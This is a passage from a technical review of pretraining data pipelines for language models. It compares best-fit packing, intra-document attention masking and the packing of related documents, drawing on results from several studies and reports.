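In this comparison, the evidence that fewer cuts help is strongest for context following, measured as the average score on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap. The mask raised that score by 1.8 points, and removing unnecessary cuts raised it by another 3.9, about two thirds of the total gain. The share was similar for natural language inference, which includes RTE. For reading comprehension, the mask accounted for 1.2 of the 2.2 points gained. In summarization, the mask alone slightly reduced overlap with the reference summaries,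 but best-fit packing more than reversed the drop. Nearly all of the small gain in commonsense and knowledge came from the mask.

These shares depend on which of the two changes is made first. No model combined best-fit packing with causal masking, so fewer cuts might help more or less when tokens can also attend to unrelated documents. The ablation also left out the code models. The baseline code model could attend to other files during training, so some of the drop in undefined names may come from the change in mask.

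The average loss did not reflect the benefit of avoiding unnecessary cuts. Perplexity on held-out text was 9.64 with causal masking and 9.53 with intra-document masking, and the second figure was the same with or without those cuts. Loss alone was a poor guide here, as it was with the broken fill-in-the-middle examples.

### Evidence from longer windows

If cuts cause the harm, best-fit packing should help less at a longer window, where there are fewer cuts to remove. Consistent with this, its gain in context following fell from 5.7 points at L = 2,048 to 2.8 at L = 8,192. Its gain on SQuAD fell from 7.8 points to 2.4, because the packed model scored 61.6% at both lengths while the concatenate-then-split model improved from 53.9% to 59.2%.

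Other results don't follow this pattern. The average gain in reading comprehension fell only from 2.2 to 1.9 points, and the gain in natural language inference rose from 3.0 to 3.4. One possible explanation is that a longer window holds more unrelated documents, so the mask may matter more. Ding and colleagues did not train a masked concatenate-then-split model at this length, so they could not test this explanation.

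A separate experiment in *Dataset Decomposition*, also from 2024, did compare all three combinations at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, with models of about 1 billion parameters trained on 103 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. Adding the mask raised the reading comprehension score from 41.5 to 42.8, and adding best-fit packing raised it further to 44.6. Packing contributed 1.8 of the 3.1 points, a somewhat larger share than in the 13-billion-parameter models.

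Packing had almost no effect on the other three groups of ordinary tests in that study. With the mask already in place, adding packing moved the commonsense reasoning score from 60.2 to 60.3 and language understanding from 64.1 to 64.0, and left world knowledge at 41.8. The average over the ordinary tests rose by 0.3. When the researchers repeated shorter runs with different random seeds, ordinary test scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a change of that size could easily be chance. The gain in reading comprehension is more convincing, especially because Ding and colleagues had found a benefit on the same kind of task.

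The same experiment helps explain why reading comprehension improves while knowledge doesn't. Best-fit packing gives the average token 1,064 earlier tokens from its own document, 14% more than the roughly 930 under concatenate-then-split. The model trains on essentially the same text either way, so it has about the same facts to learn, but best-fit packing gives it more practice at predicting words from earlier parts of the document.

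### Padding and shuffling in small models

A pipeline can also avoid unnecessary cuts by giving each document its own padded sequence. *Refining Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this with concatenate-then-split, using 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia passages with windows of 32, 64 and 128 tokens.

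Padding gave a lower final perplexity than concatenation at every window length, with 87.2 versus 91.0 at 32 tokens and 82.6 versus 102.4 at 128. However, padding needed 13% more training steps to go through the same text at the shortest window and 46% more at the longest. Chen and colleagues conclude that padding suits developers with little data and concatenation suits those with little time.

Their results are weak evidence about the effect of cuts alone, because padding removed both unnecessary cuts and unrelated text, the same two changes that Ding and colleagues had to separate. The models trained with padding also received more parameter updates. The study plots perplexity on the training sequences, which each method arranges differently, so a model may score better partly because its text is easier to predict.

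The study also varied the size of the pieces that the pipeline shuffled. At a window of 64 tokens, concatenation reached a perplexity of 118 with 64-token pieces and 207 with 16-token pieces. Filling a sequence took four of the 16-token pieces, usually from unrelated passages, so most tokens had very little useful text before them. Pieces larger than the window gave slightly higher perplexities than 64-token pieces, at 120 and 121. With these larger pieces, neighboring sequences often came from the same text, which Chen and colleagues suggest made the training data less random.

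These windows are 16 to 64 times shorter than the 2,048-token window in Ding and colleagues' experiments, and too short to hold most of the passages. The results show how much damage extreme fragmentation can do, but we can't use them to predict the effect of a few cuts in ordinary web pages.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next's comparison

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, models that use software tools over many steps to complete a task. Qwen3-Coder-Next is an open-weight model for coding agents with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Its developers used best-fit packing with a window of 262,144 tokens in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and instruction training.

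They wanted to avoid cuts because a record of an agent's work usually defines the available tools, and the format for calling them, only at the beginning. If a cut separates these definitions from the later steps, the model learns to produce tool calls without seeing the rules they follow. The same problem occurs when a Python file's imports are in a different sequence from the code that uses them.

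The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares best-fit packing with three alternatives. Besides concatenate-then-split, the developers tried two simple changes to it:

- With restart-last-document, a document that runs past the end of one sequence starts again from its beginning in the next. Every sequence then begins at the start of a document, but some documents still lose their ends, and the model trains twice on some openings.
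- With pad-last-document, padding replaces the incomplete document at the end of the sequence, and the document starts in the next one. This prevents both kinds of fragment, but 17.6% of the tokens are padding. The developers raised the total from 73 billion to 89 billion tokens to compensate.

The test asked the model to write patches, or sets of code changes, for real software bugs from SWE-bench. It measured how similar each patch was to the correct one and how often the model produced no changes, but not whether the patch fixed the bug. Both scores are averages over three ways of telling the model where the bug was.

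| Method | Fragmented documents | Similarity to correct patch (higher is better) | Empty patches (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | 30.2% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Restart-last-document | 17.8% | 17.2% | 35.8% |
| Pad-last-document | 0% | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| Best-fit packing | 0% | 17.8% | 36.3% |
| Best-fit packing, long documents split | 0% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Best-fit packing, long documents in overlapping chunks | 0% | 20.2% | 25.1% |
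| Best-fit packing, long documents dropped | 0% | 20.8% | 24.3% |

The developers conclude that less fragmentation steadily improves performance. The averages support the direction of this effect, with all three alternatives beating concatenate-then-split on both measures, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Pad-last-document and best-fit packing both have a fragmentation rate of zero, yet they differ by 1.0 point in similarity and 1.8 points in empty patches, and each is better on one measure. Best-fit packing's advantage over concatenate-then-split is not much larger, at 1.1 and 2.7 points. When the developers gave the model the exact location of the bug, the two simple alternatives produced patches slightly less similar to the correct ones than concatenate-then-split did.

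Splitting documents longer than the window in advance made a larger difference. It raised similarity by 2.4 points over plain best-fit packing and cut empty patches by 11. The reason is unclear, because Ding and colleagues' version already splits such documents and the report does not explain how the plain version handled them. The zero fragmentation rate for the split version evidently doesn't count the cuts in long documents.

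Overlapping chunks were meant to restore some of the context that a split removes, but the scores were almost the same without overlap.

Dropping long documents gave the best averages. This avoids every cut, but it also removes a particular kind of document, and that change in content may explain part of the gain. The developers concluded that a longer window might be the best solution, because fewer documents would exceed it. In the main training run, they split the documents that were still too long, which kept their text in the data.

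### Other recent uses

Other developers have adopted best-fit packing in later stages of training, where texts are often long and splitting one can do obvious damage. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an openly documented reasoning model whose developers used best-fit packing in both mid-training and fine-tuning on conversations. The fine-tuning window was 65,536 tokens, and putting one conversation in each sequence would have made more than 95% of tokens padding. With best-fit packing, padding stayed below 0.004%, or fewer than three tokens per sequence. The developers skipped conversations longer than the window, so they never had to split one.

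*PRISM* (2026), a study of mid-training, uses best-fit packing when it extends models to longer context windows. At that stage, its pipeline can split overlong documents into overlapping chunks. Splitting documents this way made almost no difference in the Qwen comparison.

The method has also been used to adapt existing models to smaller languages. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Apertus, to improve their Estonian. They packed documents into sequences of 4,096 tokens, citing Ding and colleagues' results as their reason. The adapted Llama model's average on Estonian tests rose from 54.0% to 69.5%. This improvement can't be credited to packing because they didn't train a model with a different packing method for comparison. The added training data, which included 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, could account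 for all of it.

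## Attention between unrelated documents in one sequence

Best-fit packing keeps short documents whole but, like concatenate-then-split, still puts several of them in one sequence. Under causal masking, tokens in every document after the first can attend to the unrelated text before it. Suppose a sequence contains a recipe, a news report and a Python file, in that order. The model learns to predict the first line of the Python file with only the recipe and the report as context, and it can still attend to both when it reaches the last line.

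Intra-document masking prevents tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. In Ding and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, the mask alone raised the context-following score by 1.8 points. Other experiments have found effects ranging from large gains to none.

### What a model has to learn from a boundary token

GPT-3's developers relied on an end-of-text token instead of a mask to separate unrelated documents. This was reasonable because unrelated text rarely helps predict the next word, so training should reduce attention to it, and the token marks where that text ends.

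When a recipe precedes a Python file in the same sequence, ignoring the recipe while processing the file can be difficult. The model matches queries from the file's tokens against the recipe's keys, but it computes those keys without access to the boundary token that follows the recipe, so they don't indicate that the recipe is about to end. At each token in the file, the model has to determine where the file began and give low attention scores to everything before that point.

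Those scores must be lower when there is more unrelated text. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose a token can attend to m tokens of its own document, which all get the same score, and n tokens of other documents, which all score lower by d. The share of attention that goes to other documents is then

$$\frac{n e^{-d}}{m + n e^{-d}}.$$

If a token can attend to 100 tokens from its own document and 1,000 from unrelated documents, equal attention scores would put 91% of its attention on the unrelated text. To reduce that share to 1%, the pre-softmax scores for tokens in its own document must be about 6.9 higher than those for unrelated tokens, or about 9.0 higher if there are 8,000 unrelated tokens. A mask that blocks attention between documents reduces the share to exactly zero at any length.

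### Zhao and colleagues' four conditions

The most detailed test of the mask dates from 2024. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus that combines two collections of web pages with code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. All models trained on the same documents. At windows of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, they compared four conditions:

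- Random packing (MIXChunk) fills each sequence with documents from anywhere in the corpus.
- Same-source packing (UNIChunk) also picks documents at random, but takes all those in a sequence from one source, so that code never shares a sequence with news.
- Retrieved packing (BM25Chunk) fills each sequence with similar documents from one source.
- Intra-document masking (IntraDoc) blocks attention between documents.

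The first three use causal masking, with an EOS token between documents.

Retrieved packing uses BM25, a search method that scores documents by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The program holds 3,072 random documents from one source in a buffer and picks one to start a sequence. It then adds the document most similar to the first, then the one most similar to the second, and so on until the sequence is full. Searching a small buffer instead of the whole corpus reduces computation. Even so, the program processed 50,000 tokens per second on 16 processor cores, so the full 150 billion tokens would take 35 days without more machines.

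| Window and measure | Random packing | Same-source packing | Retrieved packing | Intra-document masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048: perplexity (lower is better) | 9.20 | 8.83 | 8.55 | 8.41 |
| 2,048: in-context learning | 63.5% | 65.0% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 2,048: closed-book questions | 10.3% | 11.1% | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| 2,048: reading | 30.3% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| 8,192: perplexity (lower is better) | 9.07 | 8.85 | 8.29 | 8.08 |
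| 8,192: in-context learning | 62.4% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| 8,192: closed-book questions | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 8,192: reading | 29.6% | 30.0% | 32.7% | 33.2% |

In-context learning here means classifying short texts, for example by topic or sentiment, given worked examples in the prompt. Closed-book questions test the model's recall of facts. The reading score covers six tests in which the prompt contains the text needed to answer.

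The perplexity and reading figures in the table are recalculated from the scores for each source or test, which affects one comparison. The paper reports a reading average of 34.5% for retrieved packing at 8,192 tokens, which would put it ahead of masking, but the six test scores average 32.7%.

Masking gave the best result on every measure except in-context learning at the shorter window, where retrieved packing scored 0.4 points higher. At the longer window of 8,192 tokens, the model trained with masking scored 8.8 points higher on in-context learning than the model trained with random packing, and answered over a third more closed-book questions correctly. Same-source packing improved on random packing by less, and not at all on closed-book questions at 8,192 tokens.

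The improvement looks smaller when measured by next-token accuracy. At the longer window, the model's most likely next token was correct 59.0% of the time after random packing and 60.3% with masking. Perplexity on code fell from 7.50 to 5.01, which accounts for 36% of the average improvement in perplexity, although code makes up only 5% of the training tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unrelated context harms code more than other text.

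Part of the perplexity gap may come from the test, which presents each document alone, just as in the masked model's training. In training with causal masking, other text nearly always came before a document.

The closed-book result is the most convincing. On TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, the masked model scored 15.1% and the randomly packed model 10.9% at the longer window, while changing the worked examples in the prompt moved scores by only about one point. In-context learning scores varied much more. On SST2, a set of film review sentences, changing the examples moved scores at that window by 4 to 9 points, and the masked model scored lower than the randomly packed one, at 72.4% against 76.0%. These spreads measure only the effect of changing the prompt. Each condition had one training run at each window, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

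Moving to the longer window reduced the closed-book score from 10.3% to 8.0% with random packing, but only from 11.6% to 11.0% with masking. The larger drop with random packing could come from more unrelated text during training. It could also come from the prompts, which grew from 12 worked examples to 48, because a model that handles unrelated text badly may also do worse when its prompt contains 48 unrelated questions.

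Retrieved packing had one clear advantage over intra-document masking, on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several passages. At the longer window, it scored 14.5%, against 12.6% with intra-document masking and 10.5% with random packing. Causal masking lets a model learn to connect documents, which is useful if the documents are related.

In another test, models had to find an answer in one of 30 documents in the prompt. Masking and retrieved packing both helped when the right document came at the beginning or in the middle, so training with less unrelated text apparently made the models better at ignoring it.

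Zhao and colleagues also considered burstiness, the tendency of words to occur in clusters, which earlier research had linked to in-context learning. They measured it by how quickly word frequencies fall off within a sequence. Same-source packing and masking had almost identical values at the longer window (1.951 and 1.952), but masking scored 5 points higher on in-context learning, so burstiness can't explain the benefit of the mask.

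### How much attention crosses the boundary

To see whether models learn to ignore text before a boundary token, Zhao and colleagues joined two random documents with an EOS token and measured how much attention went from the second to the first. They call this the distraction proportion. For a token at position p in the second document, at layer l of the network, it is

$$D(l,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{l}_{p,i},$$

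where $a^{l}_{p,i}$ is the attention weight on token i of the first document, averaged over the layer's attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel. The first document had n = 256 tokens.

The share of attention going to the first document fell over the course of the second, but was still 45–52% at the second document's 256th token, averaged over layers. Among the models with causal masking, the one that used retrieved packing tended to have the lowest share.

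If attention were spread evenly, the unrelated document would receive 84% of it at the 50th token and 50% at the 256th. By the end of the test, the models attended to the unrelated document about as much as they would have if they had not distinguished between the two documents.

Counting attention to the unrelated document as distraction probably overstates the harm. The first token of a sequence often acts as an attention sink, drawing much of the attention regardless of its content, and here that token always belongs to the unrelated document. Attention to the sink is therefore counted as distraction even if it hardly changes the prediction.

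When Zhao and colleagues replaced EOS with a newline, the randomly packed model's perplexity rose by 14.6%, but its distraction proportion rose by only 3.4%. This suggests that the models had learned something useful from EOS, which helped prediction considerably but hardly changed how much attention crossed it. For the masked model, which had never seen text after an EOS, the newline slightly lowered both measures. With newlines as separators, the masked model had the lowest distraction proportion of the four.

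### Small effects at ordinary lengths

Meta found much less benefit in a far larger project. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that blocking attention between documents had "limited impact" in standard pretraining, but was important when training continued on very long sequences. Llama 3 has up to 405 billion parameters, and its main pretraining stage used sequences of 8,192 tokens, the same length as Zhao and colleagues' longer window. Meta gives no scores for this comparison, so it isn't clear how small the effect was or which tests it used.

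Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts open models, tested a mask that blocks attention between documents before training its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) compares two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained with the mask and one without, on 45 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics and Python code. The results, which appear only as charts, show the same loss curves and test scores for both models, except for a small gain on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. More than 80% of the documents had fewer than 2,000 tokens, so the model without the mask must have had plenty of unrelated text in its context.

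The Korean project *KORMo* (2025) compared causal masking with intra-document masking in models with 1.33 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. The average score was 1.1 percentage points higher with intra-document masking (44.5% versus 43.4%). All nine scores improved, but two of them, on school science questions and one version of a truthfulness test, account for more than half of the total gain. The developers used intra-document masking in their final model, which has 10.8 billion parameters.

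Two 2026 studies also favor masking. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, which trains models on samples in different encodings, reports better performance when samples in the same sequence can't attend to each other. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* finds that masking also lowers loss when training data is scarce, although attention between documents can help when they are related.

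Unrelated text may also slow learning. When Prato and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on Wikipedia articles, the model needed to process more articles before it converged if two were packed together. Blocking attention between the articles removed this difference.

### Less noise or shorter contexts

The usual explanation for why the mask helps is that it removes distracting text. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that it also helps by shortening the context. With the mask, fewer than 1% of contexts in their 8,192-token sequences reached full length. In their experiments, models trained with short windows did better on common tests than models trained on the same number of tokens with long windows.

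Results from their 1-billion-parameter models matched much of what Zhao and colleagues had found. After training on 100 billion tokens of web text with an 8,192-token window, models that masked attention between documents averaged 47.4% on nine common tests, compared with 46.3% without the mask. Reading scores rose from 25.5% to 28.7%, and scores on closed-book questions rose from 9.0% to 11.3%.

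They also shortened contexts by training a model with a window that grew from 32 to 8,192 tokens over roughly the first 64 billion tokens, without masking by document. This model scored 50.0% on the common tests, 30.2% on reading and 13.2% on closed-book questions, higher than with the mask alone. Adding the mask to the growing window lowered all three scores slightly, to 49.3%, 29.1% and 12.8%.

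These results fit the idea that shorter contexts help, but they don't rule out distraction from unrelated text. A window of a few hundred tokens also excludes most unrelated text, so the growing window and the mask may bring some of the same benefit.

Two other results suggest that shortening the context alone is not enough. Zhu and colleagues also reversed the schedule, training the model on shrinking windows before a final period at full length. With a cleaner training corpus, this model scored 52.6% on the common tests, almost the same as the 52.5% without a schedule. The KORMo developers tried limiting each token to the nearest 1,024 tokens, including those from other documents. The average stayed at 43.3%, while the document mask raised it by 1.1 points. A sliding window shortens every long context but leaves in unrelated text near the start of a document, which may be why it didn't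 help.

### Very long sequences and diffusion models

The mask might matter more in long-context extension, because a 65,536-token sequence can hold more than a hundred ordinary web pages. The evidence partly supports this. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) compares continued training of Llama 3 8B at that length with and without the mask. The mask raised the average score from 53.6 to 54.6 on long-context tasks and from 64.9 to 65.5 on short-context tasks.

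The long-context gain depends on one task, re-ranking search results, where the score rose from 20.4 to 29.4. Scores for recall, in-context learning and question answering all fell, and without re-ranking the average would have fallen by about half a point. The starting model had already trained with a document mask, so removing the mask may have caused some harm simply by changing the training conditions.

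The mask could matter even more in diffusion language models, which start from a text with many hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. These models attend in both directions, so without a mask, each document in a sequence can attend to all the others, including later ones. *UltraLLaDA* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the context of an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model by training it on books in sequences of about 64,000 tokens. It compared using a document mask, using an end-of-document token without a mask, and joining documents with neither. The scores below are from RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text.

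| Length of test text | Document mask | End-of-document token | Plain joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 88.4 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| 8K | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 16K | 77.5 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| 32K | 73.6 | 70.8 | 63.0 |

The three methods score about the same up to 8K, but at 32K the mask is more than 10 points ahead of plain joining. The end token provides much of this benefit, so this model did learn to use document boundaries. The mask's advantage at 32K comes from finding hidden sentences, where it scored 92.8, compared with 86.5 for the end token and 75.7 for plain joining. On question answering, the mask scored lowest at 29.0, compared with 36.0 for the end token and 31.0 for plain joining. Small differences here are weak evidence because each method had one training run of only 600 steps, and the end token's 5.5-point lead at 16K doesn't fit any simple trend.

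*LLaDA2.0* (2025), which describes diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters, also reports that a document mask consistently improved results during continued pretraining. This is some evidence that the benefit persists in large models, at least when attention runs in both directions.

### Why the results disagree

Window length explains part of the pattern. The gap between random packing and masking was wider at 8,192 tokens than at 2,048 on all four of Zhao and colleagues' measures. In Zhu and colleagues' cleaner corpus, masking raised scores on common tests by 1.8 points at 8,192 tokens and by 3.3 at 32,768. But length can't explain why Zhao and colleagues saw large effects at 8,192 tokens while Meta saw little effect at the same length.

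Meta's models were much larger and trained for far longer, which may have given them more opportunity to learn what a boundary token means. Effect sizes in other studies are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues found that the mask cut perplexity by 20% in a small trial with 300-million-parameter models, 13 billion training tokens and a window of 2,048. It cut perplexity by 9% in their main models at the same window, and by only 1% in Ding and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 500 billion tokens. These measurements used different text and averaging methods, so the trend is only suggestive. Hugging Face's result doesn't fit this trend, because a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens should have shown a clear difference.

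The choice of tests probably explains some of that conflict. Hugging Face relied on common multiple-choice tests, on which the mask usually has little effect. Zhu and colleagues' models gained 1.1 points on tests of this kind, but 3.2 on reading and 2.3 on closed-book questions. The gain in the Korean experiment was also 1.1 points, and Ding and colleagues' models gained 0.4 on commonsense and knowledge, differences that are easy to miss on a chart.

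The way Hugging Face measured loss might explain why its loss curves were identical; the difference in tests can't. Hugging Face plotted training loss, which for the model without the mask includes predictions made with unrelated text in the context, while Zhao and colleagues tested documents on their own. A model trained with only causal masking could do well on packed sequences and still be worse at the start of a lone document, because few documents in its training data came first in a sequence. Testing both models on packed sequences and on single documents would show whether this explains the results.

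### Speed and current practice

With an efficient attention program, the mask slows training only slightly. Zhao and colleagues' 4% slowdown would add less than two hours to one of their 40-hour training runs.

In very long sequences, the mask can make training faster. If 64 documents of 1,024 tokens share a sequence of 65,536, the mask leaves about one sixty-fourth of the token pairs to process. The saving is much smaller for training as a whole, because attention is only part of the computation. The mask saves nothing when a single document fills the sequence. Sequences therefore take different amounts of time, and some chips have to wait for others. Meta's developers let chips exchange data without waiting for each other, and found this especially useful when the mask made the workload uneven.

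Hugging Face found almost no benefit from the mask at short lengths but still used it throughout SmolLM3's training. *SmolLM3* (2025) gives faster and more stable long-context training as the reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open model, introduces the mask only for long-context extension. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, the released scripts for the earlier stages, which used 8,192-token sequences, don't turn it on. The 7-billion-parameter version therefore used the mask for less than 1% of its roughly 6 trillion training tokens.

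According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers combine the mask with concatenate-then-split in 16K sequences and restart the position numbers at each document. Zhao and colleagues continue them through the sequence. With the mask in place, the choice of numbering makes no difference in principle for models that use rotary position embeddings, the most common way to represent word order. The attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them, which is the same either way.

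## Packing related documents together

If the documents in a sequence share a subject, the earlier ones can help the model predict the later ones instead of distracting it. Attention across the boundaries between them also gives the model practice in using several texts at once. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "For 2022, FIFA set the prize money at $42m". On its own, this sentence doesn't reveal whether the sum was a record. If an earlier document mentions that the World Cup had never awarded more than $10 million, the model can predict that the next words are "the highest so far". Intra-document masking would prevent the model from using the earlier document to make this prediction.

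### Ordering a corpus by similarity

Shi and colleagues changed only the order of the documents and left the rest of the training pipeline alone. Their corpus had 235 million English web documents, or 306 billion tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. A retrieval model called Contriever turns the first 512 tokens of each document into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content.
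2. A search program finds the ten documents most similar to each one and links them to it.
3. Another program follows these links to make a path that visits every document once.
4. The pipeline joins the documents in the order of the path and cuts the stream every 8,192 tokens.

The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $E(d_i)$ and $E(d_j)$:

$$s(d_i,d_j)=\frac{E(d_i)\cdot E(d_j)}{\lVert E(d_i)\rVert\,\lVert E(d_j)\rVert}.$$

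Putting each document in a sequence with its ten closest matches would be simpler, but some documents are close matches for many others and would appear in many sequences. With a fixed amount of training, the model would then train on fewer different documents. The path avoids this repetition because it visits each document only once.

Finding the path with the highest total similarity is a form of the traveling salesman problem, which no known method can solve exactly at this scale. The program therefore builds the path one document at a time, starting at a document with few links and always moving to the most similar linked document that it hasn't visited. When the current document has no unvisited links, the program jumps to another unvisited document with few links.

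Take six documents, P to U, and link each only to its closest match:

```
links    P-Q 0.9    Q-R 0.8    Q-S 0.6    T-U 0.7
path     R  Q  P  |  S  |  T  U
```

The program starts at R, which has one link, and moves to Q. It then chooses P over S because P is more similar to Q. P has no links to unvisited documents, so the program jumps to S, and then to T for the same reason. S therefore sits between P and T and is linked to neither. Starting with documents that have few links makes this less common, because those documents are the most likely to end up without a linked neighbor.

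The search took 6 hours on 32 GPUs, and building the path took 12 hours on 20 CPUs. Training the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, took nine days on 128 GPUs. The search therefore used less than 1% as many GPU-hours as training, not counting computing the embeddings.

The last step is ordinary concatenate-then-split, which cuts documents about as often as it does when they are in random order. Any difference in scores should therefore come from which documents are placed next to each other. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

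| Test | Random order | Closest matches, with repeats | Similarity path |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, seven classification sets | 70.1 | 65.5 | 74.9 |
| Reading comprehension, six sets | 37.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| HotpotQA, one of the six | 10.5 | 14.4 | 21.9 |
| NQ-Swap | 39.6 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| MemoTrap | 48.4 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA, with ten retrieved passages | 48.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |

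The in-context learning averages are recalculated from the seven individual scores. The paper reports lower averages (66.0 for random order and 71.3 for the path), but the gain is about the same.

The score on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from more than one article, more than doubled. On TriviaQA, retrieved passages slightly lowered the score of the model trained in random order but raised the score of the model trained on related documents by 3.6 points. Packing related documents together apparently taught the model to make better use of the text it is given. Its recall of facts didn't improve, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it may even memorize less, since during training it can often look up a detail in an earlier document.

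### Near-duplicates

The web contains many near-identical copies of the same page, and a search for similar documents will group them together. If two copies share a sequence, the model can predict the second by copying the first, which leaves little training signal for learning anything else from the second. Shi and colleagues found that this also made training unstable. They used the search's similarity scores to remove near-duplicates.

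Removing near-duplicates was essential. In a comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.2 with random order and 7.3 with the similarity path, but 8.3 with the path when near-duplicates were kept. Grouping documents into 11,000 broad topics and drawing each sequence from one topic gave 7.9, which suggests that closely related neighbors help more than neighbors that only share a broad topic.

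Paraphrases seem to be less of a problem than copies. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* describes 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens of real web text, plus up to 32 rewrites of each document by a larger model. Adding the rewrites, shuffled among other documents, lowered the loss as much as training on 1.48 times as much real text would have. Joining each document to its own rewrites raised this figure to 1.64. Putting the original last worked slightly better. The researchers suspect this is because the rewrites are usually less detailed, so the model has to do more than copy to predict the original.

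### SPLiCe and longer windows

Long documents are rare, so related short ones can also serve as training data for long context windows. *Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization* (Staniszewski, Tworkowski et al., 2025) presents a method for this called SPLiCe. It starts a sequence with a random document, adds the k most similar documents that it hasn't used yet, then does the same for each of those until the sequence is full. With k = 1, this produces a chain, much like a stretch of the similarity path. A larger k produces a tree that branches from the first document.

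They tried three ways to find related documents: BM25, the word-matching method that Zhao and colleagues used in their retrieved packing; Contriever; and, for code, the folders of the original repository. In models with 270 million parameters, all three gave lower perplexity on code and scientific papers than random packing, and BM25 did slightly better than the other two. To limit copying, they used a code collection whose developers had already removed near-duplicates.

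In the main experiments, the researchers trained existing models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a further 2 to 5.4 billion tokens to extend their context windows to 32,000 tokens. Half of this data was an ordinary mixture, packed randomly. The other half, packed either randomly or with SPLiCe, was code for the smallest model and code plus Stack Exchange questions and answers for the two larger ones.

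On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, the 13-billion-parameter model improved from 89.2% to 92.4% with 1,560 examples in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 73.9% to 79.3%. Gains on DBpedia, another classification test, ranged from 0.2 to 3.0 points. In a test of finding one sentence in a long text, the model trained with SPLiCe succeeded wherever the sentence was, while the one trained with random packing succeeded only when it was near the end. Both methods scored about the same on short tasks.

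Staniszewski and colleagues also tested whether the documents had to be related. They replaced some of the documents that BM25 had chosen with random ones from the same collection of code, then measured average perplexity on code and scientific papers.

| Share of random replacements | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.10 |
| 25% | 3.13 |
| 50% | 3.16 |
| 75% | 3.19 |
| 90% | 3.22 |
| Ordinary random packing | 3.23 |

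The benefit shrank steadily as more of the neighbors were chosen at random, and it was almost gone when 90% were. This is good evidence that the relatedness of the documents matters, not just whether they are all code. It also suggests that the search doesn't have to be very accurate, since about half of the benefit remained when half of the choices were random.

### Recalling articles for multi-hop questions

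The experiments so far mainly tested how well a model uses text in its prompt. Prato and colleagues (2025) asked whether packing related documents together also helps a model combine facts from memory. They continued pretraining Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind two sets of multi-hop questions, which need facts from several articles. The question sets were the easy part of HotpotQA and a tenth of 2WikiMultiHopQA.

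Each question comes with a list of articles, some containing the answer and others serving as distractors on similar subjects. For each pass over the data, the researchers drew articles at random from each list and packed them into sequences of 1 to 10 articles, with attention across articles. They trained each model until its loss stopped improving, then fine-tuned it to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering a question.

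These results are for Llama 3.2 3B. A recalled article counts as hallucinated if its title is correct but its text doesn't match the original.

| Articles per sequence | HotpotQA: correct titles | HotpotQA: hallucinated recall | HotpotQA: correct answers | 2WikiMultiHopQA: hallucinated recall | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2% | 31.2% | 56.7% | 21.8% | 62.3% |
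| 2 | 69.9% | 14.2% | 64.9% | 5.2% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 21.4% | 66.9% | 4.6% | 78.5% |
| 6 | 71.9% | 24.9% | 67.5% | 4.6% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 69.6% | 28.4% | 66.2% | 7.7% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 44.5% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 77.3% |

Packing two articles together more than halved hallucinated recall on HotpotQA. The rate rose again with larger groups, and with ten articles it was higher than without packing. Prato and colleagues suggest that the model starts to blend articles that it often sees together.

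Answers were most accurate with six articles, even though hallucinated recall was already rising. Both can rise together because a small error in a recalled article often doesn't affect the answer. For example, Gemma recalled an episode of the television series *Gotham* as the 67th instead of the 68th. This counted as hallucinated recall, but Gemma still correctly answered that the characters came from DC Comics.

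The other models also benefited. Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 58.6% to 64.6% with four articles, then fell to 57.7% with ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, the study reports only groups of two, which raised accuracy from 64.3% to 72.3%.

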